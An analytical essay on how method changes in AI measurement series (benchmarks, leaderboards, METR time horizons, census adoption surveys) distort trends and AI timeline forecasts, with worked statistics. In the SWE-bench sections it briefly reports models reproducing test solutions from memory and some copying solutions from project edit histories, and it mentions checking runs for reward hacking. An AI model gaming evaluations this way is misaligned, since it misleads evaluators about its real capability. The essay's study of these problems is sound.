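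The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the best model in the same 500-question test scored 20% and the fifth-best 18%, the index would be 0.97, even though the models got most of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a new type of model may end it. Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have plenty of room to rise.

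Saturation depended less on age than Epoch's estimate suggests. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If most benchmarks saturated within three years, nearly all of the five-year-old ones should have been saturated. Part of the discrepancy may come from how researchers choose which old benchmarks to study.

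Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index, but longer tests also have a real advantage because they can detect smaller differences between models. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

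Many benchmarks also have faults that may end their usefulness before scores reach the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks.

### Three closures in 2025

Hugging Face closed the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, nine months after replacing all the tests in a second version. Hugging Face's announcement of that version, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, reported 2 million visitors in ten months and said the tests ran on spare capacity on the company's research computers.

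A month before the closure, Hugging Face found that its grading program was rejecting correct answers to mathematics problems because of how models had written them. The program could miss a boxed answer, for instance, or treat 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024, and the average score on these problems rose by 4.66 percentage points. Scores for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek almost tripled.

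On 14 March a Hugging Face user called burtenshaw described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead". The user did not explain the decision in the post but welcomed the many leaderboards run by other groups as an alternative to "leaning on a single company". *OpenEvals*, the page of the Hugging Face team that ran the leaderboard, confirms that the project is archived and says it evaluated more than 11,000 models.

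The final results of both versions are still public, and the first version's are in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. The ranking from a particular week is harder to find. In a forum thread, *Archived versions of Open LLM Leaderboard*, a user who asked for dated copies learned only that the data might be in the project's edit history.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research organization, announced in *Leaderboards* that its site would stop accepting submissions in mid-May 2025 but that the institute planned to keep showing past results.

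Papers with Code was a larger loss, because it collected results from across the field. For each task and dataset, it showed which published model scored best and linked to that model's code. Meta, its owner, shut it down in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), and the address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers. Codesota presents itself as the website's successor, so it has an interest in describing the gap the closure left, but Coursera, an online education company, gives the same month. Meta's reasons for the closure are unclear.

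Much of the data survived. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds the evaluation tables, about 300,000 links between papers and code, and 576,000 paper abstracts. Hugging Face notes that the files date from the end of July. Some data that researchers had stored on the website was not transferred. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud asked whether to upload lost datasets again and could find nobody who knew what would happen to them.

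The archive has enough data to redraw any chart of best scores up to July 2025. To extend one, someone has to collect new results and decide which are comparable with the old ones. Volunteers and the website's staff used to do this.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to correct an earlier benchmark, presenting it as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

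OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that it did not specify.

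About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been largely due to this limit.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled a required setting from the software's release notes in its reasoning.

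OpenAI competes on these scores, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But its audit was thorough, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. Epoch AI also independently labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's series ended in February 2026, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still reports results on the benchmark, using 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold that same month, so if its newer scores are used to extend OpenAI's series, a rise where the two meet could come from the change of tester, the new scaffold or better models.

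OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and had withdrawn its recommendation by the summer of 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review classed 27.4% of the problems as broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

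The high score is itself evidence that something was wrong. Some of the broken problems were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete solutions, but roughly a quarter of all the problems had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of that quarter could score at most about 75% to 77%, yet one model reached 80.3%. It must have passed some of them, either by happening to choose the solution the tests expected or by finding it elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it caught some models copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

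### The series that survive

Some series end because the tests have become too easy for models, as happened to the first set of tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Others end because nobody pays for the work, as with the Dutch survey of crime victims. An organization might also drop a series because the results are embarrassing, but that is harder to document, since few organizations would admit it, and none of the closures described here is a clear example.

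The series still running today are a biased sample of those once used. Suppose researchers released 100 benchmarks in the same year, half of them saturated within three years, and operators then stopped updating 40 of the saturated ones. A study that looked only at benchmarks with current results would find 60, of which 10 were saturated. It would report a saturation rate of 17% instead of the true 50%.

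Akhtar and colleagues may have run into this problem. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from large AI developers, but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current results. They excluded BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of language tasks, for lack of suitable data. These exclusions could help explain why their oldest benchmarks seemed barely more saturated than the newest. But requiring five reports also favors popular benchmarks, which developers may have worked harder to beat, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

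Replacing tests that have become too easy can also hide progress, as with Artificial Analysis's index. When Hugging Face introduced its second set of tests in June 2024, the top model averaged only 43 out of 100. Someone who compared average scores on each year's popular benchmarks might therefore see little improvement.

In incident databases, the bias may be in the opposite direction. If a database that loses its volunteers closes and one that gains volunteers survives, the remaining series will rise more steeply than the two combined would have.

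The same bias affects the count of 12 series. A series has to last a while to become prominent, so the sample misses those that failed early. Two closures in 32 years of observation suggest that a series lasts about 16 years on average, which is hard to believe in a field where OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks within months.

A fairer estimate would start from a list of the benchmarks that existed on a past date and follow all of them, including those nobody updates any more. The Papers with Code archive could supply such a list for July 2025.

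## What a break does to a trend, and how series can be joined

When the method behind a series changes every couple of years, a growth rate measured over several years will probably span at least one break. The resulting distortion depends on the size of the jump and when in the period it occurs.

### The effect of a jump on a fitted line

Analysts usually estimate a growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the values. Suppose the points are evenly spaced over a period T, and a change of method adds δ to the natural logarithm of every value after a fraction f of the period. A δ of 0.1 raises the values by about 10%.

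The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance between the values and their dates, divided by the variance of the dates. For evenly spaced points, the variance is T²/12. A share 1 − f of the points comes after the break, and their average date is fT/2 later than the average for the whole series. The jump therefore adds δ(1 − f)fT/2 to the covariance, and dividing by the variance gives:

false slope = 6δf(1 − f) / T

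The BTOS series ran for 26 months, from September 2023, before the Census Bureau reworded its question, and had run for 32 months by May 2026. That makes f about 0.81 and T about 2.67 years. The rate jumped from 10% to 17.3%, so δ = ln(17.3/10) = 0.55, and:

6 × 0.55 × 0.81 × 0.19 / 2.67 = 0.19 a year

Fitting a single line across the break multiplies the estimated yearly growth factor by e^0.19, or about 1.2. If adoption actually grew by 50% a year, the estimate would be a little over 80%.

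This calculation assumes that the change in wording caused the whole jump. If the old question would have given 11% in November, as firms' expectations suggested, δ is 0.45 and the false growth is about 17% a year instead of 21%.

A jump distorts a fitted line most in the middle of the period, where it adds a false slope of 1.5δ/T, and has little effect near either end. An analyst who uses only the first and last values gets a false slope of δ/T wherever the jump falls. For the BTOS, that slope is 0.21 a year.

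Waiting for more data does not help at first, because each new round makes the period longer but also moves the break closer to its middle. For a line that starts in September 2023, the false growth peaks at 0.22 a year after 39 months, in December 2026, and does not fall to half that until about March 2030.

A better remedy is to let the line jump at the break:

log of the rate = a + b × time + δ × (1 after the break, 0 before)

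The slope b then depends only on changes within each part of the series, which makes the estimate less precise. If the noise is independent from one round to the next, the standard error of the slope rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − 3f(1 − f)). For the BTOS this is an increase of 36%, and a break in the exact middle of a series would double the standard error.

The formula also assumes the same growth before and after the break, which is doubtful here. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the old-wording results and used a statistical criterion to choose where they met. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls this exploratory, because searching for the best date invalidates the usual significance tests. Goldschlag dates the faster rise to the start of 2025, about six months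 after firms began to expect more use of AI.

Both dates are well before the wording changed, so the new question did not cause the acceleration. The same search on the joined series would probably have put the bend closer to November 2025, and an analyst could then have dismissed a real acceleration as an effect of the new wording. Poleg's *Firms using AI* plots the two wordings as separate series with a visible gap, which avoids the problem but doesn't give the reader a single growth rate.

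### Errors of level and errors of slope

A break can make a series too high or too low by a constant factor, or it can make the trend too steep or too flat. These errors have very different effects on the date at which a quantity reaches some threshold. If a time horizon starts at h and doubles every d days, it reaches H after:

d × log₂(H / h) days

If the starting level is too high by a factor of k, the true date is later than the projected one by d × log₂(k), where d is the doubling time, however distant the threshold is. A factor of 2 makes it later by one doubling time. A factor of 10 makes it later by 3.3 doubling times, which is about 650 days at METR's doubling time of 196 days but only about 300 days at 89. The same error in level therefore shifts the date less when growth is faster.

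An error in a trend's slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the trend is extended. Going from a horizon of 5 hours to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, takes 5.06 doublings. That would take about 990 days at METR's 196-day doubling time, 660 days at 131, and 450 days at 89. Reaching 10 hours takes only one doubling, so the slowest and fastest of these rates differ by 107 days.

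If a forecaster uses a doubling time of 196 days when the right figure is 131, the predicted date is 65 days too late for every doubling in the forecast. After two doublings, this error is about as large as the error from a starting value that is double the correct one, and after more doublings it is larger.

Many revisions change both the level and the slope of a trend. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered time horizons, but according to METR (2026) it had a smaller effect on earlier models, so it also reduced the slope. If it had cut every horizon by 20%, the trend would have reached each threshold about 42 days later (0.32 doublings of 131 days) with the same slope.

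### Why METR's trend since 2019 did not move

METR calculated that moving to version 1.1 of its task suite made estimated growth since 2023 about a fifth faster, but the estimated doubling time since 2019 only changed from 195.8 to 196.5 days. METR had not re-measured any model from before 2023, and it used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both fits.

A rough calculation shows how much those three points steady the line. METR published an old and a new value for seven models. Measured in doublings, the changes range from −1.2 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to +0.6 for GPT-5. Fitting a line to these seven changes against the models' release dates shows how much the new values tilt the trend:

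| Models in the fit | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| Seven re-measured models since 2023 | +0.55 doublings a year |
| The same seven, plus GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with no change | +0.05 doublings a year |

The result for the seven models is close to METR's, since shortening the doubling time from 165 days to 131 adds 0.58 doublings a year. Adding the three old models cuts the effect to a tenth. Their release dates are so far from the average that they account for nearly two-thirds of the variation in dates, and the calculation sets their changes to zero.

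Based on these figures, the doubling time since 2019 should have shortened from 196 days to about 190. METR used more models, some of which may have lengthened the estimate, and the new points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the long trend is robust. If METR had been able to rerun the three old models and their horizons had halved, roughly as GPT-4's did, the doubling time would have been about 174 days. The horizons might also have hardly changed, since all 73 added tasks came from HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks, whereas the oldest models succeed mainly at very short tasks, many of which come from a separate set.

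### The robustness check of November 2026

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in those times and considered failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14% when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which METR put at 320 minutes, could then be anywhere from 2.3 hours to more than 12 hours.

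The two findings are consistent because a constant error shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR's figure, models reach each threshold about 157 days sooner, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail at a task would have needed longer than those who succeed. Barry's correction for noise in the human times would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%. The two adjustments address different problems, and applying both might give values close to METR's original ones.

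ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which would bias the doubling time. If it did, the listed times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and growth would be faster than it looks. Suppose the right time for a task near Opus 4.5's horizon were twice the listed one, while the times for tasks near GPT-4's were correct. The 6.5 doublings between the two models would become 7.5, and a doubling time of 131 days would shorten to about 114. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

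### Ways to join two series

There are several ways to turn an old and a new series into one, and each relies on something that the data may not show:

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The cases measured both ways are typical of the rest | There are few shared cases, or they all lie at one end of the scale |
| Ratio linking | One factor converts every old value into a new one | The factor differs by group, by level or over time |
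| Chain-linking | Each link between neighbouring versions is sound | Small errors all point the same way and accumulate |
| Anchors | The anchor keeps its meaning | Contamination or a silent update changes the anchor |
| Re-measuring the past | The old cases still exist, and the new method suits them | Developers have withdrawn models, or the cases were survey answers |

### A ratio link for the BTOS

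A ratio link multiplies the old values by the ratio of the new value to the old one at the break. For the BTOS, that ratio is 17.3 / 10 = 1.73, so the early 2024 figure of 4.6% becomes 8%.

The factor of about five from the European data, which greatly overpredicted the first result under the new wording, would turn 4.6% into 23%.

The factor of 1.73 joins the two series on the assumption that the true rate did not change between the last old round and the first new one. If the old question would have given 11% by November, the factor is 1.57 and the early-2024 rate becomes 7.2%.

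Instead of multiplying the old values by a ratio, an analyst could add the 7.3-point gap to each one, which puts early 2024 at 11.9%. Adoption then grows by 45% by November 2025, but it more than doubles under the ratio link. A third option is to multiply the odds, which are the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that do not. This gives 8.3% for early 2024, almost the same as the ratio link, because the two methods differ little when shares are small. The ratio link fails at higher levels because it would turn any old rate above 58% into more than 100%. A single jump at one date is not enough to determine which method is right.

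The factor also varied by industry and was about 1.5 in professional services and 2.6 in manufacturing. Applying the national factor of 1.73 to the old manufacturing rate gives 8%, but the rate under the new question was 12%. For professional services, it gives 39%, compared with 33% under the new question.

These differences can distort even the national figure for earlier years. The national factor is an average of the industry factors, weighted by where the firms that answered yes to the old question were:

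national factor = sum over industries of (share of old-wording users × industry factor)

If consultancies and law firms made up a larger share of users in early 2024 than in autumn 2025, the right factor for early 2024 was lower than 1.73.

Linking each industry separately would deal with this but would add noise. Goldschlag puts the standard errors for industry rates at about 1 to 3 percentage points. Even with a standard error of 1 point on each rate, the 95% interval for the manufacturing factor runs from about 1.4 to 3.8.

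The factor may also have drifted within each industry. Perhaps few firms in early 2024 used AI for marketing or accounting unless they also used it in production. If the factor was only 1.4 then, the rate on the new definition was 6.4%, and adoption grew 2.7-fold by November 2025 instead of 2.2-fold. Drift in the factor distorts the estimated growth, whereas an error of constant proportion distorts only the level. Detecting drift would take overlaps at two different dates, and the Census Bureau has not published any.

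### What an overlap can show

A single ratio can be misleading, as METR's overlap shows. Across the seven models with both an old and a new horizon, the ratios run from 0.42 to 1.55 and tend to rise with the model's horizon. Their geometric mean is 0.96, which taken alone could suggest that the two versions need no adjustment.

A more flexible link lets the ratio depend on the level:

log(new horizon) = c + m × log(old horizon)

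If the ratio between the old and new scales were constant, the slope m would be 1. For the seven models, m is about 1.26, so each doubling on the old scale counts as 1.26 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, METR's new figure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, also links METR's two versions on a logarithmic scale and reports slopes between 1.13 and 1.28, depending on which model is left out.

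This kind of link is risky outside the range of the shared models. A link fitted to the seven shared models would cut an old horizon of 30 seconds to about 9 seconds. Carrying the old value over, as METR did for its three oldest models, leaves it at 30 seconds. No model with a horizon that short was measured in both series, so the data can't be used to choose between the two values.

According to the audit, detecting a 10% departure from a link would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems. METR re-measured 14, and the audit had only six shared systems for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Those two tests also differ in content, answer choices and the reasoning they require, so a link between them joins measures of somewhat different abilities.

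The number of systems needed depends on which ones the testers choose. The standard error of m is inversely proportional to the spread of the old scores, so doubling the spread reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of systems. The audit therefore recommends panels of shared systems or test items, chosen in advance to cover the whole score range and different families of models.

Adding models or tasks would improve the overlap much more than running the same few models more often. Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of pairs of a model and a METR task, whereas they would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent.

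When two scales have no common unit, an analyst can match percentiles. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, set one of its thresholds at 12 points on the ECI. For other rankings, it repeated the analysis with thresholds at the same percentile of its collection of papers, which were 94.7 points on Arena and 5.0 on Artificial Analysis's index. This method doesn't require a constant ratio between the scales, but the conversion holds only for that collection. With papers from other years or fields, 12 ECI points might correspond to a different gap on Arena.

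### Chain-linking

Statistical offices update the basket of goods in a consumer price index over time. To keep the index continuous, they compare each basket with the next over a short overlap, then multiply the price changes together, so no single overlap has to span the whole period.

Models tested on several AI benchmarks can link those benchmarks in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the ECI. The method does not use dates, so the fitting procedure did not simply impose the roughly linear rise in estimated capabilities over time.

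Errors build up along a chain of linked series. If each link has an independent error of about 10%, the total error after four links is about 20%. If every link is 10% too high, the total is 46% too high. AI benchmarks may be prone to errors in the same direction, because their makers tend to test new versions on the newest models. If METR had used GPT-5 as its only link, it would have multiplied every old horizon by 1.55. This would have raised the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 8.4, but rerunning the model on the new tasks gave 3.5.

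An analyst also has to know when a benchmark's version changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) infers this from Artificial Analysis's published results. It treats a benchmark as a new version if more than half of the models scored on two consecutive dates changed score, and the median change was at least one percentage point. The final scale has 40 test versions from 33 benchmark fields. Some models connect distant periods. For example, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 test versions between 2024 and 2026.

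The rule is useful when a benchmark's operator keeps no change log. However, it would miss a correction that affected only the strongest tenth of the models, which is where a forecaster would most notice the difference.

### Anchors

The ECI uses two models as anchors. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a benchmark instead. The index needs a capability scale to distinguish a price cut from a switch to a weaker model. To set that scale, the paper holds the difficulty and slope of GPQA Diamond constant and places other benchmarks relative to it.

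The index does not depend on where the scale starts or how large its unit is. If every model's capability were overstated by the same amount, the estimated price changes would stay the same, but gradual drift would alter them. If more GPQA answers leak into training data each year, for example, new models will look more capable than they are, and the quality-adjusted price will seem to fall faster than it does.

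*The Price of Intelligence* tests its anchors for this kind of drift and refits the scale with a different set. Across pairs of anchors, the median rank correlation between the resulting orders of models was 0.81. This is good agreement overall, but many models could still change places. The correlation is also little evidence about drift, because contamination that raised all new models' scores by a similar amount would barely change their order.

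### Re-measuring the past

Rerunning stored models with the new method removes the need for a conversion factor if the models have not changed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also depends on that assumption, so it treats an updated model as a separate version even when the product name stays the same.

The new method also has to suit the old model. An old model may do badly because a new scaffold requires tools it was never trained to use. Its low score would then partly measure the scaffold, and growth since that model would look faster than it was.

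Time is another limit. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to adapt the scaffold, repeat failed runs and check for reward hacking. Evaluating the 23 models at the low end of the audit's estimate would take five to eleven months if they were tested one after another. At the recent pace METR has measured, the leading models' horizons would double at least once in that time.

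## Effects on forecasts of AI timelines

Anyone who extends a series into the future has to worry about changes of method that have not happened yet, as well as those already in the data. The argument that this makes forecasts of AI timelines less reliable has four steps:

1. Prominent forecasts extrapolate published series such as METR's time horizons.
2. Changes of method move these series by enough to matter over the period of the forecast.
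3. Forecasters rarely allow for such changes.
4. Their dates are therefore less certain than they state.

The argument works well for predictions about the next year or so, but it adds much less to predictions about AGI, which are very uncertain for other reasons.

### Forecasts built on METR's trend

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) describes METR's doubling time as "load-bearing" for predictions about AI's economic effects and risks. For example, the forum post that used version 1.1 of METR's tasks derived tenfold yearly growth in time horizons. Its author thought this pace suggested a median of three years to AGI, while expecting growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. If growth did not slow, models would have time horizons of about six months by early 2028, which the author thought was probably enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies.

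The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has a more elaborate model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends METR's trend to the time horizon that the forecasters guess this milestone requires, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up AI research. It also lets the trend curve upward, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

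### New models or new methods?

A forecaster may move a date because AI models got better, because someone measured them differently, or because the forecaster changed their mind about something else. The forum post compared METR's original doubling time of seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months after METR updated its tasks. But the seven months covered all models since 2019, and the 3.5 months covered only recent ones. For models released since 2024, METR's old tasks had already given a doubling time of 109 days, or growth of 10.2 times a year. The choice of period therefore explains the jump from 3.3 to 10. The new tasks added evidence for the faster rate, but the old tasks could have supported the same headline.

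The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts four times in a year. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publish separate dates:

| Update | Change in the dates | Change in the measurements | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | – | New model of how AI speeds up AI research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | METR's version 1.1 | New AI models; Kokotajlo's lower requirement for the milestone |
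| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two measures added alongside time horizons | Changes to the forecasting model |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic | Apparent doubling of the pace of progress |

The largest change to the forecasts in years came in December 2025 and had little to do with METR. The forecasters say improvements in their modeling changed their views more than the new evidence did.

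The causes are easiest to separate in the April update. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They cited the faster trend in version 1.1, strong results from new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and further analysis of the existing data. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

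A purely exponential version of the forecast, which multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed, shows roughly how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.1 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 12.4 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 10.8. With Kokotajlo's old assumptions, the milestone is 68 months away. The shorter doubling time reduces this to 50 months, and the lower requirement reduces it to 43. (The real model curves upward, so its dates are earlier and moved by about a year and a half instead of two years.)

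The project does not say how much of the shorter doubling time came from METR's new tasks. METR's own doubling time for models since 2023 fell by 21% between the two versions. The same percentage cut would reduce Kokotajlo's 5.5 months to 4.4 and account for 14 of the 18 months saved. It would also bring Lifland's almost exactly to 4.5. This is only a rough estimate because METR attributes the differences between its versions partly to random noise. The forecasters could get a better answer by running their model on the old data, then on the new data for the same AI models, and then with the newer AI models added.

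It is reasonable to update a forecast when a measurement improves. But much of the shift to a date a year and a half earlier may have come from new measurements of models that already existed in December, and a reader who saw the shift would probably conclude that AI had sped up since then.

### Replacing the time horizon

By August the forecasters thought relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added forecasts based on the revenue of the leading AI company and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

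The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, which gives:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months, or May 2028

The result is sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. Starting there would take 44 months, until spring 2030.

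Forecasters who switch from time horizons to uplift still face methodology drift. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, of 4. The first figure is a median from people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. METR measured uplift in a randomized trial, but its *Progress Report* (2026) calls that method "now unreliable". Some developers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

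In November the forecasters moved their dates again, mainly because of another new measurement. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The measure was an internal index that combines many tests, and its growth rose from about 15 to 29 points a year. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches a simple calculation:

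1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

A speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their August model. All of them now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

The size of the surprise depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of test questions. With other assumptions about difficulty, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.08 for a speed-up of 1.1, which would probably have surprised nobody, and at 2.5 for a speed-up of 2.9. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is best because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

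The methods behind the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have also changed. In August the project decided that its dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had previously implied an allowance for slowdowns, which some of the forecasters had not made. The milestones also differ from one update to the next. Readers can add further inconsistencies when they compare forecasts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old forecast's most likely year with dates from the new model, which used median settings. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI can be compared like for like, and it moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

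### Allowing for a change of method

Some forecasters leave room for error. In December Lifland forecast the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's estimate, mostly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. In August Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Their stated reasons concern their own model and the future course of AI, not future revisions of METR's series.

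Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows why a specific allowance for methodology drift might help. On 14 January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th around 40.

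Less than two months later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra concluded that the January forecast was much too low, though without taking the 12-hour figure literally. Some of the evidence did not depend on METR's curve. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

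Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours looks narrow compared with the measurement noise. It represents the middle 60% of the forecast and spans a factor of 2.7. If METR's error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the middle 60% of its distribution for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 3, and Cotra's range also had to cover a year of uncertain progress. If Cotra meant the range to cover progress alone, adding noise of this size would widen it to about 12 to 51 hours. The noise was already large in January, when the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

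METR's staff have warned readers not to treat its time horizon estimates as precise. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. After the Opus 4.6 result, Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### How to score a forecast when the test has changed

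Cotra's forecast became hard to score in May, when METR declared its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The last model on the old chart, an early Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. In November METR introduced a new task suite, and GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks in it that take people about a working week.

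The verdict on the January forecast depends on which result counts and how one converts it:

| Result used | Time horizon | Verdict on the January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on the old tasks | At least 16 hours | Undecided |
| GPT-6 Astra on the new tasks | About 40 hours | At the top of the middle range |
| The same, if the new tasks lengthen horizons by 55% | 26 hours | Close to the median |
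| The same, if the new tasks shorten horizons by 30% | 57 hours | Too low |

The 55% is the increase METR found for GPT-5 when it last changed its tasks, and the 30% is the cut that Barry's analysis of noisy human times suggested. Neither comes from measurements comparing the old suite with the new one. All the numerical results in the table are well below the March guess of over 100 hours, but that guess was about software tasks like those in METR's old suite, and the new suite has more open-ended work.

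Cotra also doubts that the unit will keep its meaning, because one person has to do a typical one-hour task but several people can share a month-long project. A colleague has therefore proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. If METR adopted that unit, a forecast in hours of one person's work would need another conversion.

Prediction markets have to settle on an answer, so their creators write rules in advance for changes to the underlying statistics. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* matches one in AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026. The answer is the highest score Epoch reports as of 31 December, and the latest official scores count even if Epoch revises its method, rescales the scores or changes the benchmarks. If the scores "change their meaning",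 Lifland, who settles the question, may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

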